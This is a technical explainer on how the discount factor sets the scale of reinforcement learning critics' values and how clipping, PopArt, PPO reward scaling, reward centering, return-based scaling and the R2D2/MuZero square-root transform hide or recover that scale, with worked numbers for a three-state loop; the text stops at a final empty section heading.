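# How value rescaling and normalization hide the scale of reinforcement learning critics

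## Why the size of a critic's output depends on the discount factor

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from rewards. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It chooses actions using its policy, which maps each state to probabilities over actions. Because an action may lead to reward only much later, most agents also learn to predict how much reward is still to come. The critic is the part of the agent that makes this prediction, usually a neural network or one output branch of a network that also produces the policy.

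"All future reward" can be infinite, so the critic needs a better-behaved target. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which the weight of a reward shrinks with each step of delay. The return from time t is then

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

and the value of a state, V(s), is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows its policy. (An action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in s and following the policy from then on.) A raw value is an expected return in the reward units of the environment, for instance points in a game.

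Critics rarely wait for the whole return before learning. They rely on the Bellman equation, which states that the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the value of the state that follows:

V(s) = E[R + γV(s′)].

During training, the agent adds the reward it has just observed to γ times the critic's estimate for the next state, then moves the critic's estimate for the current state towards this sum, called a bootstrapped target. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) uses a longer version that includes several observed rewards before the critic's estimate. Both sums make sense only if the rewards and the estimate are in the same units, which becomes a practical problem when a designer changes the critic's units.

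### The effective horizon and the bound

The discount weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count: 5 at γ = 0.8, 10 at 0.9, 100 at 0.99. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give it a concrete reading. Suppose that at every step the world ends with probability 1−γ. The expected undiscounted sum of rewards before the end then equals the discounted value, and the expected lifetime is 1/(1−γ) steps. (The phrase has a second, unrelated use: in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) it measures how hard an environment is to solve, and can stay short even when the only reward comes at the end of a long episode.)

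If no single reward is larger in size than r_max, the largest possible value follows at once:

|V(s)| ≤ r_max(1 + γ + γ² + …) = r_max/(1−γ).

The upper bound on the values a critic may have to predict therefore rises tenfold between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, and tenfold again at γ = 0.999, the setting Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) used for Atari games in *Observe and Look Further*. The games stay the same, because the discount factor is in practice a setting of the agent. Researchers mostly leave it out when they report results. As Castro (2025) points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, they train Atari agents on discounted reward but publish undiscounted scores. Even a perfect critic whose output is in points therefore does not predict the published score.

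### What a discounted value consists of

The bound is a worst case. For a continuing task, one that never ends, there is a more exact account of where the size of a value comes from. Write r̄ for the average reward per step under the policy, and split every reward into r̄ and the deviation from it, R − r̄. The discounted sum of the constant part is r̄/(1−γ), whatever the starting state. What remains is the discounted sum of the deviations. As γ nears 1 this second sum does not blow up, because good and bad deviations cancel over time. It settles at the differential value of the state: how much better or worse it is to start there than in an average state. Hence

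V(s) = r̄/(1−γ) + differential value of s + error,

where the error goes to zero as γ goes to 1. Dewanto and Gallagher trace this formula to David Blackwell's work on dynamic programming in 1962; Arthur Veinott gave the full series in 1969, with the error written out in powers of (1−γ)/γ. It is the Laurent decomposition of the discounted value. The first term is the offset, the part that all states share.

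Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, illustrate the decomposition with a loop of three states. The agent moves from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A, for ever. The step from A to B pays 3 and the others pay nothing, so the average reward is 1. The Bellman equation gives V(A) = 3 + γV(B), V(B) = γV(C) and V(C) = γV(A). Substituting around the loop,

V(A) = 3/(1−γ³), V(C) = γV(A), V(B) = γ²V(A).

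| γ | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) | Bound, 3/(1−γ) | Offset, 1/(1−γ) | Spread, V(A) − V(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.148 | 3.934 | 4.918 | 15 | 5 | 2.213 |
| 0.9 | 11.070 | 8.967 | 9.963 | 30 | 10 | 2.103 |
| 0.99 | 101.007 | 98.997 | 99.997 | 300 | 100 | 2.010 |

(Naik and colleagues print two decimals, and at γ = 0.99 they cut the last two values off instead of rounding them, to 98.99 and 99.99.)

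The offset grows twentyfold from the first row to the last, while the gap between the best and worst states shrinks slightly, from 2.21 to 2.01. With the offset subtracted, the values for A, B and C are 1.15, −1.07 and −0.08 at γ = 0.8, and 1.007, −1.003 and −0.003 at γ = 0.99. They approach the differential values, which are 1, −1 and 0. The error term for A is (1−γ²)/(1+γ+γ²), which is 0.148 at γ = 0.8 and 0.007 at γ = 0.99.

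Many textbook statements of the decomposition, including the one in Dewanto and Gallagher, assume an aperiodic process, but this loop returns to its states at fixed intervals. Starting from A, the running total of reward minus average cycles through 2, 1, and 0 and never converges. The discounted total does converge, and it approaches the mean of those three numbers as γ goes to 1. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, therefore define the differential value, which they call the bias, as the limit of V(s) − r̄/(1−γ) as γ goes to 1. This limit exists in every finite problem, periodic or not.

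The critic has to learn the offset even though it doesn't affect which state is better. At γ = 0.99, an error of one per cent in V(A) is about 1.0, which is half the difference in value between A and B; at γ = 0.8, the same relative error is 0.06. Bootstrapping also learns the offset slowly, especially when γ is close to 1. If all three estimates start at zero and each sweep applies the Bellman equation to every state, V(A) reaches 87 per cent of its final value after nine sweeps at γ = 0.8, but only 63 per cent after 99 sweeps at γ = 0.99.

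For a given γ, the offset depends only on the average reward. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gets the same offset of 100 for γ = 0.99 in a different task whose average reward is also 1. Adding a constant c to every reward raises every value by c/(1−γ). If each step of the loop gave one more point of reward, the three values at γ = 0.99 would be about 201, 199 and 200, with the same gaps and ranking.

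### Where 1/(1−γ) misleads

Values grow in proportion to the effective horizon when rewards keep arriving, but not when an episode's only reward is a 1 at the end. In that case, a state k steps before the reward has value γ^k, which is at most 1 under any discount factor, even though the ceiling r_max/(1−γ) is 100 at γ = 0.99. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) prove a more general result for undiscounted episodes in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* If rewards are non-negative and sum to at most 1 in any episode, every value the agent can encounter lies between 0 and 1, however long the episode. Some designers build this range into the critic. For example, *Adaptive Variance for Changing Sparse-Reward Environments* (2019), a paper on tasks with one reward at the end, clips the critic's output to between 0 and 1.

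In such a task γ mainly affects the differences between states. Fifty steps from the goal the value is 0.00001 at γ = 0.8 and 0.61 at γ = 0.99, so a higher discount factor brings the values of distant states closer to those of near ones. Pohlen and colleagues note that raising γ shrinks the difference in value between neighbouring states without reward. They blame this for unstable training, since a network easily confuses two neighbours whose targets are almost equal. On a step without reward V(s) = γV(s′), so the difference is (1−γ)V(s′). Next to the final reward of an episode, this difference is 0.2 at γ = 0.8 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Between B and C in the loop it is 0.98 and 1.00, because V grows by about the same factor as 1−γ shrinks. In a continuing task, raising γ therefore leaves the absolute difference between neighbours about the same and reduces only the relative difference.

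"The scale of the values" can therefore mean at least three things, and papers on normalization do not always specify which. The bound, r_max/(1−γ), depends only on the largest reward and the discount factor. The offset is r̄/(1−γ) in a continuing task. The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest state values. In the loop at γ = 0.99, the bound is 300, the offset is 100 and the spread is 2.

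*Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues, 2019) proves that the spread of the optimal values, unlike the offset, has a bound that does not depend on the discount factor. The proof covers continuing tasks where the agent can travel between all the states that matter. If D is the spread of the differential values, each value lies within D of the offset at every discount factor, so the values spread over at most 2D. For the loop, D is 2, which gives a bound of 4, and the largest actual spread is 3, at γ = 0. Zurek and Chen show that when the goal is a high average reward, the number of samples an agent needs in the worst case grows in proportion to D, even though their method solves a discounted problem whose horizon gets longer as the data accumulate. This is a reason to regard the spread as the quantity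 that matters for learning.

Dividing returns by the effective horizon therefore normalizes the wrong quantity. In *Return-based Scaling*, Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) call it "overly conservative" because the largest possible error grows with the horizon, but the typical error is often much smaller. In the loop, it would turn 101.007 and 98.997 into 1.010 and 0.990, so the critic's outputs for the best and worst states would differ by only 0.02.

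### Why designers hide the scale

Most of the schemes in this field were developed around the Atari benchmark, a suite of 57 video games on which researchers often run one algorithm with one set of hyperparameters. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) reports top scores in these games ranging from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. Hessel and colleagues list three things that set the scale of the returns: the size of the rewards, how often they come, and how good the agent already is. Nobody can determine the scale before training starts, because the agent changes the size of its own targets as it improves.

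*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) explains why large targets disturb the training of a neural network by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Let the critic be f(x) = W·h(x) + b, where h stands for all the lower layers and W and b are the weights and bias of the last layer. With a squared loss, the step for W is proportional to the error f(x) − Y, where Y is the target. This is appropriate, because bigger targets need bigger weights in the last layer. But the gradient reaches the lower layers through W, so their step is proportional to W times the error. Both factors grow with the size of the targets, so the step grows with the square of that size. Doubling the targets makes the lower layers move four times as far, which serves no purpose because W already accounts for the size.

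By this rule, the twentyfold growth of the offset in the loop would make the steps in the lower layers four hundred times larger. This is an upper estimate, because the bias b can absorb an offset that all states share, and W then needs to be only as large as the spread requires. Until b reaches that offset, however, the errors are as large as the offset. Schaul and colleagues found an extreme case in Skiing, a game with large negative rewards at each step. A critic that started near zero could take 500 million frames before its average value was accurate, and initializing b to a sensible value removed the delay.

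In a modern agent with only one critic, scale matters less than the quadratic argument suggests. Most agents now use Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, which cancels much of the scale. When Schaul and colleagues rescaled the errors of a well-tuned Atari agent with a single critic head, performance hardly changed, and they credit Adam for that. With plain gradient descent, the same agent played about as well as chance at every learning rate they tried. Scale mattered more when they gave the agent ten heads on a shared network, one for each combination of five discount factors from 0 to 1 and two versions of the reward. The losses of the heads then typically differed about a hundredfold between discount factors, and the large losses dominated the small ones. Balancing them improved performance substantially, though with only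 one training run per game. Adam cannot do this balancing because it adjusts the gradient in the shared layers only after the contributions of the heads have been added together.

### Reward clipping

The early fix was to change the rewards. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, and left zero rewards unchanged. This kept the error derivatives small enough for one learning rate to work for all the games. The paper acknowledged as a drawback that the agent can no longer tell a large reward from a small one.

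Clipping works surprisingly well. Hessel and colleagues trained a single IMPALA agent on all 57 games at once, and its median score was 59.7 per cent of human level with clipping and 0.3 per cent without. But clipping changes what the critic predicts. Where all rewards are positive whole numbers, a critic trained on clipped rewards predicts the discounted count of future rewards, not their discounted sum. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth up to 1,600 points and a pellet a few dozen at most, and clipping makes them equal. Van Hasselt and colleagues report that the clipped agent did not favour ghosts over pellets, while an agent trained on the true rewards learned to hunt ghosts. Pohlen and colleagues point out that if Bowling consisted of one throw, any policy that knocks over at least one pin would be optimal under clipped rewards. Schaul and colleagues count Bowling and Skiing among the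 games that clipping makes impossible to solve.

Clipping rewards can also lead to higher scores. In Time Pilot, van Hasselt and colleagues saw the agent with true rewards rush to shoot the mothership and reach the next level, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. One reason they give is that at γ = 0.99 both agents look only a dozen or so seconds ahead. Clipping also gave the best mean score of all the scaling methods that Schaul and colleagues compared in single-head agents, and even in Ms. Pac-Man a policy that pursued clipped reward could end with the higher total. Designers of Atari games tended to reward players often for doing the right thing, so counting rewards is a decent strategy in those games, but there is no reason to expect the same of other tasks.

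Clipping has two further drawbacks for anyone who wants to read a critic. First, the values still depend on the discount factor. If the 3 in the loop is clipped to 1, the values at γ = 0.99 are 33.67, 33.00 and 33.33, with an offset still twenty times as large as at γ = 0.8. Scales also still differ between games, since rewards come more often in some than in others. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that typical gradient sizes ranged over almost four orders of magnitude across games with clipping, compared with more than six without. Second, clipping has no inverse. With clipping, the critic would learn a value of 33.67 for state A whether the step to B gave a reward of 3 or 3,000, and no calculation on its output can recover which.

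The later schemes leave the rewards unchanged and transform the quantity that the critic learns. The last layer produces a head output, and a separate computation, the readout, converts it to a scalar value. Affine normalization subtracts a shift and divides by a scale, both estimated from the targets during training; PopArt is the best-known example. Monotone non-linear transforms compress large values more than small ones and preserve their order. The game-playing agents R2D2 and MuZero use a roughly square-root curve (the h-transform), and DreamerV3, an agent that learns inside its own model of the environment, uses a logarithmic one (symlog). Categorical critics output probabilities over a fixed list of values, and the readout averages the values, weighted by those probabilities. Some agents combine the last two methods, as DreamerV3 does by putting a categorical critic on a logarithmic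 scale.

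## Running statistics: PopArt and related normalizations

Affine normalization usually shifts targets by their mean and scales them by their standard deviation. In supervised learning, researchers can compute both statistics once because the data exist before training starts. A reinforcement learning agent has to estimate them during training, and each time the estimates change, the same head output corresponds to a different raw value. In 2016, van Hasselt and colleagues proposed PopArt ("Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets"), which compensates by adjusting the critic's last layer whenever the estimates change.

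### How PopArt works

The last layer computes the head output n(s) = W·h(s) + b, where h(s) stands for the activations of the layer below. The readout uses two further numbers, a shift μ and a scale σ:

V(s) = σ·n(s) + μ.

When a target Y arrives, in reward units, the algorithm takes three steps.

1. It updates a moving average of the targets, μ_new = (1−β)μ + βY, and one of their squares, ν_new = (1−β)ν + βY². The new scale is σ_new = √(ν_new − μ_new²). The step size β sets how fast old targets lose their weight: at β = 0.0003 the averages cover roughly the last 3,300 targets.
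2. It rewrites the last layer: W_new = (σ/σ_new)W and b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new.
3. It normalizes the target to (Y − μ_new)/σ_new and takes an ordinary gradient step that moves n(s) towards it.

The rewrite cancels the change in the statistics exactly, for every state at once:

σ_new(W_new·h + b_new) + μ_new = σW·h + σb + μ − μ_new + μ_new = σ(W·h + b) + μ.

For example, at γ = 0.8 the three values in the three-state loop have mean 5 and standard deviation 0.905. If the last layer has a single input h, equal to 1 in A, −1 in B and −0.111 in C, then W = 1.222 and b = 0.045 reproduce the values. If new targets then change μ to 6 and σ to 1.5, the rewrite gives W_new = 0.738 and b_new = −0.639.

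| State | Head output before | Raw value before | Head output after rewrite | Raw value after rewrite | Raw value if the last layer stayed as it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.268 | 6.148 | 0.098 | 6.148 | 7.901 |
| B | −1.177 | 3.934 | −1.377 | 3.934 | 4.235 |
| C | −0.091 | 4.918 | −0.721 | 4.918 | 5.864 |

Without the rewrite of W and b, the value of A would jump from 6.15 to 7.90 even though the agent had learned nothing new about A. The rewrite keeps the raw values unchanged but changes W, b and all the head outputs, so comparing last-layer weights across checkpoints can be misleading.

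Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the effect of the rewrite on a small regression task. A network received the binary digits of random integers from 0 to 1,023 and had to output the integer. Every thousandth example was an outlier, the integer 65,535. Normalization without the rewrite allowed a larger learning rate than plain gradient descent, but the error on the ordinary numbers rose sharply after each outlier because the new statistics had altered every output. The best β for this version was 0.0001, which updated the statistics slowly enough to limit the damage. With the rewrite, the best β was about 0.3, so the statistics could adjust to an outlier at once, and the overall error was much lower.

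Under plain gradient descent, PopArt provably produces the same raw predictions and the same lower layers as an ordinary network without normalization whose lower-layer steps are divided by σ². This division cancels the steps' quadratic growth with the target scale, so in this setting the change of units does not affect the layers below the last one.

### The bound on normalized targets

The agent updates the statistics with each new target before normalizing it, so the normalized target stays bounded however large the reward is. Let d = Y − μ be the distance of the new target from the old mean. The updates then give Y − μ_new = (1−β)d and σ_new² = (1−β)σ² + β(1−β)d². Even if the old σ is zero, the absolute value of the normalized target is at most √((1−β)/β), which is just under 100 for β = 0.0001. A designer can compute this bound without knowing anything about the rewards.

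The bound depends on the order of the steps. Hessel and colleagues, who adapted PopArt to actor-critic agents in 2018, take the gradient step first, then update the statistics and rewrite the last layer. They report that updating the statistics first wasn't necessary in their experiments. In their order, however, the agent divides an outlier by a σ that does not yet reflect it, so the bound no longer holds.

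### Where the horizon goes

If a PopArt critic has learned the loop perfectly at each of three discount factors, and the agent visits the three states equally often, the critic's statistics and head outputs are as follows.

| γ | μ | σ | n(A) | n(B) | n(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.905 | 1.268 | −1.177 | −0.091 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.859 | 1.246 | −1.203 | −0.043 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.821 | 1.227 | −1.223 | −0.004 |

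Between the first row and the last, the raw value of A rises from 6.1 to 101.0, while its head output falls only from 1.27 to 1.23, because μ and σ absorb the entire effect of the horizon. Naik and colleagues cite a general result that explains why μ equals the offset. A policy's values, weighted by how often the policy visits each state, average r̄/(1−γ) at any discount factor. In practice μ matches the offset only roughly, since μ averages over recent targets, some of which come from older policies or from a critic that is still learning.

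A head output of 1.23 can thus mean 101 points or 6. Its sign doesn't indicate the sign of the return either; for example, B has a head output of −1.22 and a raw value of 99. The head outputs preserve only the order of the states and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Converting them back to reward units requires μ and σ, so a checkpoint must include both. They are easy to forget because gradient descent doesn't train them, and a file of trained weights may leave them out. Multiplying all rewards by 1,000 multiplies μ and σ by 1,000 and leaves the head outputs unchanged. The head outputs therefore hide the scale of the rewards as thoroughly as clipping does, but PopArt's μ and σ make it possible to recover that scale.

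The scale σ measures the spread of the *targets*, which is wider than the spread of the values when rewards are random. If every reward in the loop has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the agent trains on complete returns, the noise accumulates over the horizon. σ becomes 1.90 at γ = 0.8 and 7.14 at γ = 0.99, and the head outputs for A are 0.61 and 0.14. If the agent instead trains on one-step bootstrapped targets, each target includes only one reward's noise, and the outputs are 0.85 and 0.78. The raw values are the same in all these cases, so two PopArt critics with identical values can have head outputs that differ several-fold only because one bootstraps earlier.

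σ doesn't have to be a standard deviation either. Van Hasselt and colleagues describe one variant that divides the standard deviation by a chosen constant, to make the normalized targets larger or smaller, and another that picks μ and σ so that a fixed share of the targets, say 99 per cent, are between −1 and 1. They leave open whether the mean and variance are the best choice. The readout σ·n(s) + μ is valid for all these choices of μ and σ.

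### One set of statistics per task

In the original Atari experiments, van Hasselt and colleagues replaced reward clipping with PopArt and trained the agent on the true rewards. The typical gradient size then ranged from about 1 to 20 across 95 per cent of the games, a far narrower range than with clipping. The overall effect on scores was smaller. PopArt did at least as well as clipping in 32 of 57 games, with a median gain of 0.4 per cent and a mean gain of 34 per cent. Results varied widely between games, with large improvements in some, such as Centipede and Gopher, and large losses in Video Pinball and Star Gunner. For an agent that learns one game at a time, PopArt's main advantage is that it leaves the agent's objective unchanged.

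The case is much stronger when one network learns many tasks. Hessel and colleagues gave the critic one output per game, each with its own μ and σ, while all games shared a single policy that did not receive the game's identity. An episode in one game trains only that game's value output. The policy update weights each action by (G − μ)/σ − n(s), where G is the estimated return after the action. This weight equals the raw advantage, which is G minus the critic's predicted return, divided by that game's σ. A game with huge scores therefore has no more influence on the shared policy than a game with small ones.

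PopArt raised the agent's median score on the 57 Atari games from 59.7 to 110.7 per cent of human level with clipped rewards, and from 0.3 to 107.0 per cent with unclipped rewards. A control with separate value outputs but no normalization did slightly worse than the plain agent, so the extra outputs do not explain the gain. On DmLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in a three-dimensional world, PopArt raised the mean score (capped at human level for each task) from 58.4 to 72.8 per cent in the test that included held-out levels.

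A head output means little without the learned statistics. An output of 0 represents an average situation and corresponds to a value of μ, which, within one network, rose above 2,500 points in Crazy Climber but never passed 15 in Bowling. In Crazy Climber and Q*bert, the statistics also changed by several orders of magnitude during training, so two checkpoints of the same agent need different values of μ and σ.

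Hessel and colleagues average the targets within each stretch of 100 steps and then update the statistics once with that average, so σ reflects the spread of these averages, which vary less than single targets. The loop is an extreme case because every stretch of 100 steps has nearly the same average. At γ = 0.99, σ would be about 0.008 instead of 0.82, and the head outputs for A and B would be about ±123. The effect should be much milder in real games, which vary more from stretch to stretch, but PopArt outputs still don't necessarily have a standard deviation of 1.

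PopArt remains in use. *Randomized Advantage Transformation (RAT)* (2026) uses it to normalize the value targets of a policy-gradient method and adjusts the value network to match. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to critics that predict whole distributions over several kinds of reward, with separate statistics for each kind. It sets β to 0.0003, the value Hessel and colleagues used without tuning.

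A recent test suggests that PopArt works better with large rewards than with small ones. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) trained A2C, a simple actor-critic agent, on Catch, a small game about catching a falling object. With all rewards multiplied by 1,000, the agent scored 0.996 with PopArt and 0.002 without, on a scale where random play gets 0 and perfect play gets 1. With the smallest multipliers, both versions stayed near zero. One possible reason is that the moving averages let σ rise much faster than it falls. Starting from σ = 1 with β = 0.0003, a single target of 1,000 raises σ to about 17, but σ needs some 46,000 updates to fall to 0.001 when the targets are tiny. Implementations also set a minimum σ, which would have a similar effect.

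*K-Score* (2026) objects to running statistics in general, calling them heuristic and poorly suited to rewards whose distribution shifts as the policy changes. It instead proposes a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements, and treats each observed return or advantage as one. The objection applies less to PopArt than to plain standardization, because PopArt's rewrite preserves the raw values when the statistics change. It does not affect the readout as long as the agent stores the shift and scale it used.

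### Reward scaling in PPO

Implementations of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm, often apply normalization earlier, to the rewards themselves. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) lists this step among nine additions in the standard code that the PPO paper mentions barely or not at all. The code keeps a running discounted sum of the rewards, R_t = γR_{t−1} + r_t, and divides each reward by the standard deviation of that sum, without subtracting a mean. It then usually clips the result to a range such as −10 to 10.

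The sum looks backwards, over past rewards, while a return looks forwards. In the loop this makes no difference in the end: the sum cycles through the same three numbers as the state values, so the divisor settles at PopArt's σ, 0.905 for γ = 0.8 and 0.821 for γ = 0.99. The reward of 3 becomes 3.31 or 3.66, and a perfect critic emits these values:

| γ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.79 | 4.35 | 5.43 |
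| 0.99 | 123.09 | 120.64 | 121.86 |

PPO's scaling divides without subtracting, so the offset remains. The scaling hides the unit of reward but not the horizon.

It also has no counterpart to PopArt's rewrite, so when the divisor changes, the critic's old outputs are in outdated units and the critic has to relearn them. The divisor can drift for a long time. At γ = 0.99, the running sum in the loop starts at 0 and climbs to about 100, which inflates the standard deviation. If the code weights all past steps equally, the divisor is 6.9 after 10,000 steps and still 1.08 after a million. Between those two points, the correct output for state A would rise from 14.6 to 94, and it would eventually approach 123, even though the state's raw value never changes. If a PPO critic's outputs grow sixfold between checkpoints, a shrinking divisor may be the only cause.

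Multiplying the critic's output by the divisor in use when the checkpoint was saved undoes the scaling. The environment wrapper stores this divisor separately from the network, so it is easily lost. Even with the right divisor, the result is only approximate if the critic lags behind changes in the divisor or if the code clipped any rewards.

Not every PPO critic is trained on rewards scaled this way, so knowing that a critic was trained with PPO is not enough to tell what units it uses. Engstrom and colleagues tuned several PPO variants for simulated robots, and the best settings scaled rewards by the spread of the returns, by the spread of the rewards or not at all, depending on the variant and the robot. According to Naik and colleagues, the popular Stable-Baselines3 library includes the scaling and the clipping. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement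 Learning in Continuing Tasks*, ran PPO without return normalization.

The scaling does help learning. Engstrom and colleagues trained agents with all 16 combinations of four of the additions on two simulated walking tasks, with a separate search for the learning rate each time, and found reward scaling necessary for the highest scores. But the running estimate may not be the part that matters. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that scaling more than doubled the average reward on three walking and hopping tasks, and that division by a simple constant worked just as well. With a constant, an interpreter has one number to look up and no drift to worry about. (Many PPO implementations also normalize the advantages. That affects only the policy's updates and leaves the critic's units alone.)

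### Reward centering

Reward centering, a method from Naik and colleagues, does the opposite of PPO by subtracting without dividing. It estimates the average reward and subtracts it from every reward before it reaches the critic. In the loop, the rewards 3, 0, 0 become 2, −1, −1. This removes the offset from the values and leaves them close to the differential values.

PopArt's μ also removes the offset from the head output, but PopArt leaves the bootstrapped target in raw units and preserves the raw estimates. Those estimates therefore still have to rise to 100 by bootstrapping, and μ rises with them. A centered critic's estimates don't need to rise this way once the agent knows the average reward, which is a single number and much quicker to learn.

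The obvious estimate of the average reward is a running mean of the observed rewards. It goes wrong when the agent learns about one policy from data that another policy produced, for instance from a store of old experience, because it then converges to the average of the wrong policy. The authors therefore also adjust the estimate, R̄, with the critic's own errors:

δ = R − R̄ + γV(s′) − V(s), V(s) ← V(s) + αδ, R̄ ← R̄ + ηαδ.

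Here α and η are step sizes. If the estimate of the average reward is off by k, every value is offset by k/(1−γ). In the loop, where the true average is 1, an estimate of 0.9 leaves an offset of 0.5 at γ = 0.8 and 10 at γ = 0.99. Anyone who reads the outputs as differential values will be wrong by that amount.

With the error-driven update, some offset remains even after perfect training. Wan and colleagues show that, for a critic that stores one value per state, V(s) converges to the raw value minus η/(1−γ+ηN) times the sum of all raw values, where N is the number of states. In the loop, with η = 1/16 and γ = 0.99, the estimate R̄ ends at 0.95, and 5.1 of the original offset of 100 remains. At γ = 0.8, 2.6 of 5 remains. The remaining offset is 1/(1−γ+3η), which stays below 5.4 however close γ comes to 1, so centering keeps the offset from growing without limit as the horizon lengthens. Adding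 R̄/(1−γ), with the R̄ that the agent stored, still recovers the raw values exactly.

Naik and colleagues tested the effect of centering on a queuing task where the agent accepts or rejects jobs that pay 1, 2, 4 or 8. They recorded the typical size of the highest action value in the states the agent met towards the end of training. Without centering, it was 26.6 at γ = 0.9, 267.9 at 0.99 and 1,434 at 0.999. With centering, it was 0.12, 0.42 and 0.51. The uncentered value at 0.999 is only about half of what it would be with tenfold growth from 0.99, which suggests that the critic had not finished learning the offset.

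Wan and colleagues tested centering on larger tasks, adding it to four algorithms on 15 simulated robot tasks without fixed time limits. The average gain in reward ranged from 9 per cent for PPO to 158 per cent for SAC, another actor-critic algorithm. The SAC average is misleading because one swimming task contributed a gain of 2,273 per cent; over the other 14 tasks, the average gain was about 7 per cent. Centering helped most clearly when rewards were shifted. Adding 100 to every reward ruined the performance of almost all the uncentered agents but did not hurt the centered ones. With centering, a discount factor of 0.999 still hurt performance in many tasks, though much less than without it. Centered agents coped with any discount factor in the smaller tasks of Naik and colleagues, but these later results imply that a large offset is only part of what makes long horizons hard.

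Reward centering is unsuitable for episodic tasks. Naik and colleagues give the example of a maze in which the reward is −1 at every step until the agent reaches the exit. The average reward is −1, so every centered reward is 0, and the agent no longer gains anything by leaving. PopArt avoids this problem because it shifts the targets without changing the rewards.

### Scaling the errors instead

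Schaul and colleagues wanted the benefit of normalization without any change of units. Their return-based scaling leaves rewards and targets as they are and divides only the critic's error, the difference between target and prediction, by a scale σ:

σ² = Var[R] + Var[γ]·E[G²].

The discount factor has a variance in this formula because it is set to zero on the last step of an episode. In a task that never ends, that variance is zero, so the second term is zero too. The loop never ends, so its σ is √2, about 1.41, at every discount factor. The trained critic still outputs 101.007 for state A at γ = 0.99, so an interpreter doesn't need to undo any scaling.

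The formula approximates the spread of the errors early in training, and its derivation assumes that rewards, values and changes in value are roughly independent of one another at that stage. It also explains the paper's warning against dividing by the effective horizon. The standard deviation of the returns grows with about the square root of the horizon if rewards come in random order, and it hardly changes in an orderly task like the loop.

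The main evidence for scaling the errors comes from an agent with ten value heads. Without scaling, the heads' losses differed by a factor of a hundred, so those with high discount factors and unclipped rewards dominated training. Scaling each head's error separately made all ten more accurate, especially those with low discount factors. PopArt with separate statistics for each head also beat the unscaled agent. It came close to return-based scaling on some measures, but its median score was far lower.

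PopArt can fail when training on Asterix, where the six-digit score counter resets at a million, giving the agent a single reward of −1,000,000. Under PopArt, the size of the loss jumped repeatedly and the agent's play collapsed each time. Return-based scaling, which uses statistics over all the data the agent has seen, remained stable. Schaul and colleagues attribute PopArt's failure to the short memory of its averages. Their settings, which they did not tune, may also have contributed. With β = 0.001, the bound would keep normalized targets within ±32, but they also capped σ at 1,000 for stability, and under that cap a reward of −1,000,000 becomes a normalized target of about −1,000.

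## The square-root transform of R2D2 and MuZero

PopArt relies on running statistics, so the meaning of its head outputs changes during training. A function that stays fixed throughout training avoids this. Pohlen and colleagues passed the critic's targets through such a function, h, which compresses large values much more than small ones. They designed it for a deep Q-network that learned from unclipped Atari rewards. R2D2, MuZero and Agent57, three Atari agents from 2019 and 2020, later adopted it.

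### The function and its inverse

The h-transform is

h(x) = sign(x)(√(|x|+1) − 1) + εx,

where ε is a small positive constant, 0.01 for Pohlen and colleagues and 0.001 in the later agents. The function maps 0 to 0 and treats losses as the mirror image of gains. Its slope,

h′(x) = 1/(2√(|x|+1)) + ε,

is positive everywhere, so h preserves the order of values and has an inverse. To find the inverse for a positive output y, write s for √(x+1). Then y = s − 1 + ε(s² − 1), a quadratic equation whose positive solution is s = (√(1+4ε(y+1+ε)) − 1)/(2ε). Since x = s² − 1, and negative values follow by symmetry,

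h⁻¹(y) = sign(y)[((√(1+4ε(|y|+1+ε)) − 1)/(2ε))² − 1].

With ε = 0.001, the two parts of h contribute as follows.

| Raw value x | Root part, √(x+1) − 1 | Linear part, εx | h(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.414 | 0.001 | 0.415 |
| 100 | 9.05 | 0.1 | 9.15 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10 | 109 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 1,000 | 1,999 |
| 100,000,000 | 9,999 | 100,000 | 109,999 |

Very close to zero, h halves its input. Above a few points it behaves like a square root, until its square-root and linear terms become equal at about 1/ε², which is a million for ε = 0.001 and 10,000 for ε = 0.01. Beyond that, the linear term dominates and the compression stops.

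The purpose of the linear part is to keep the slope of the inverse of h at or below 1/ε. Without it, h would flatten as values grow and its inverse would steepen without limit, so a tiny error in the head output could become an arbitrarily large error in raw value. With it, an error of 0.01 in the head output produces an error in raw value of at most 10 for ε = 0.001, and at most 1 for ε = 0.01.

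### What the curve does to the horizon

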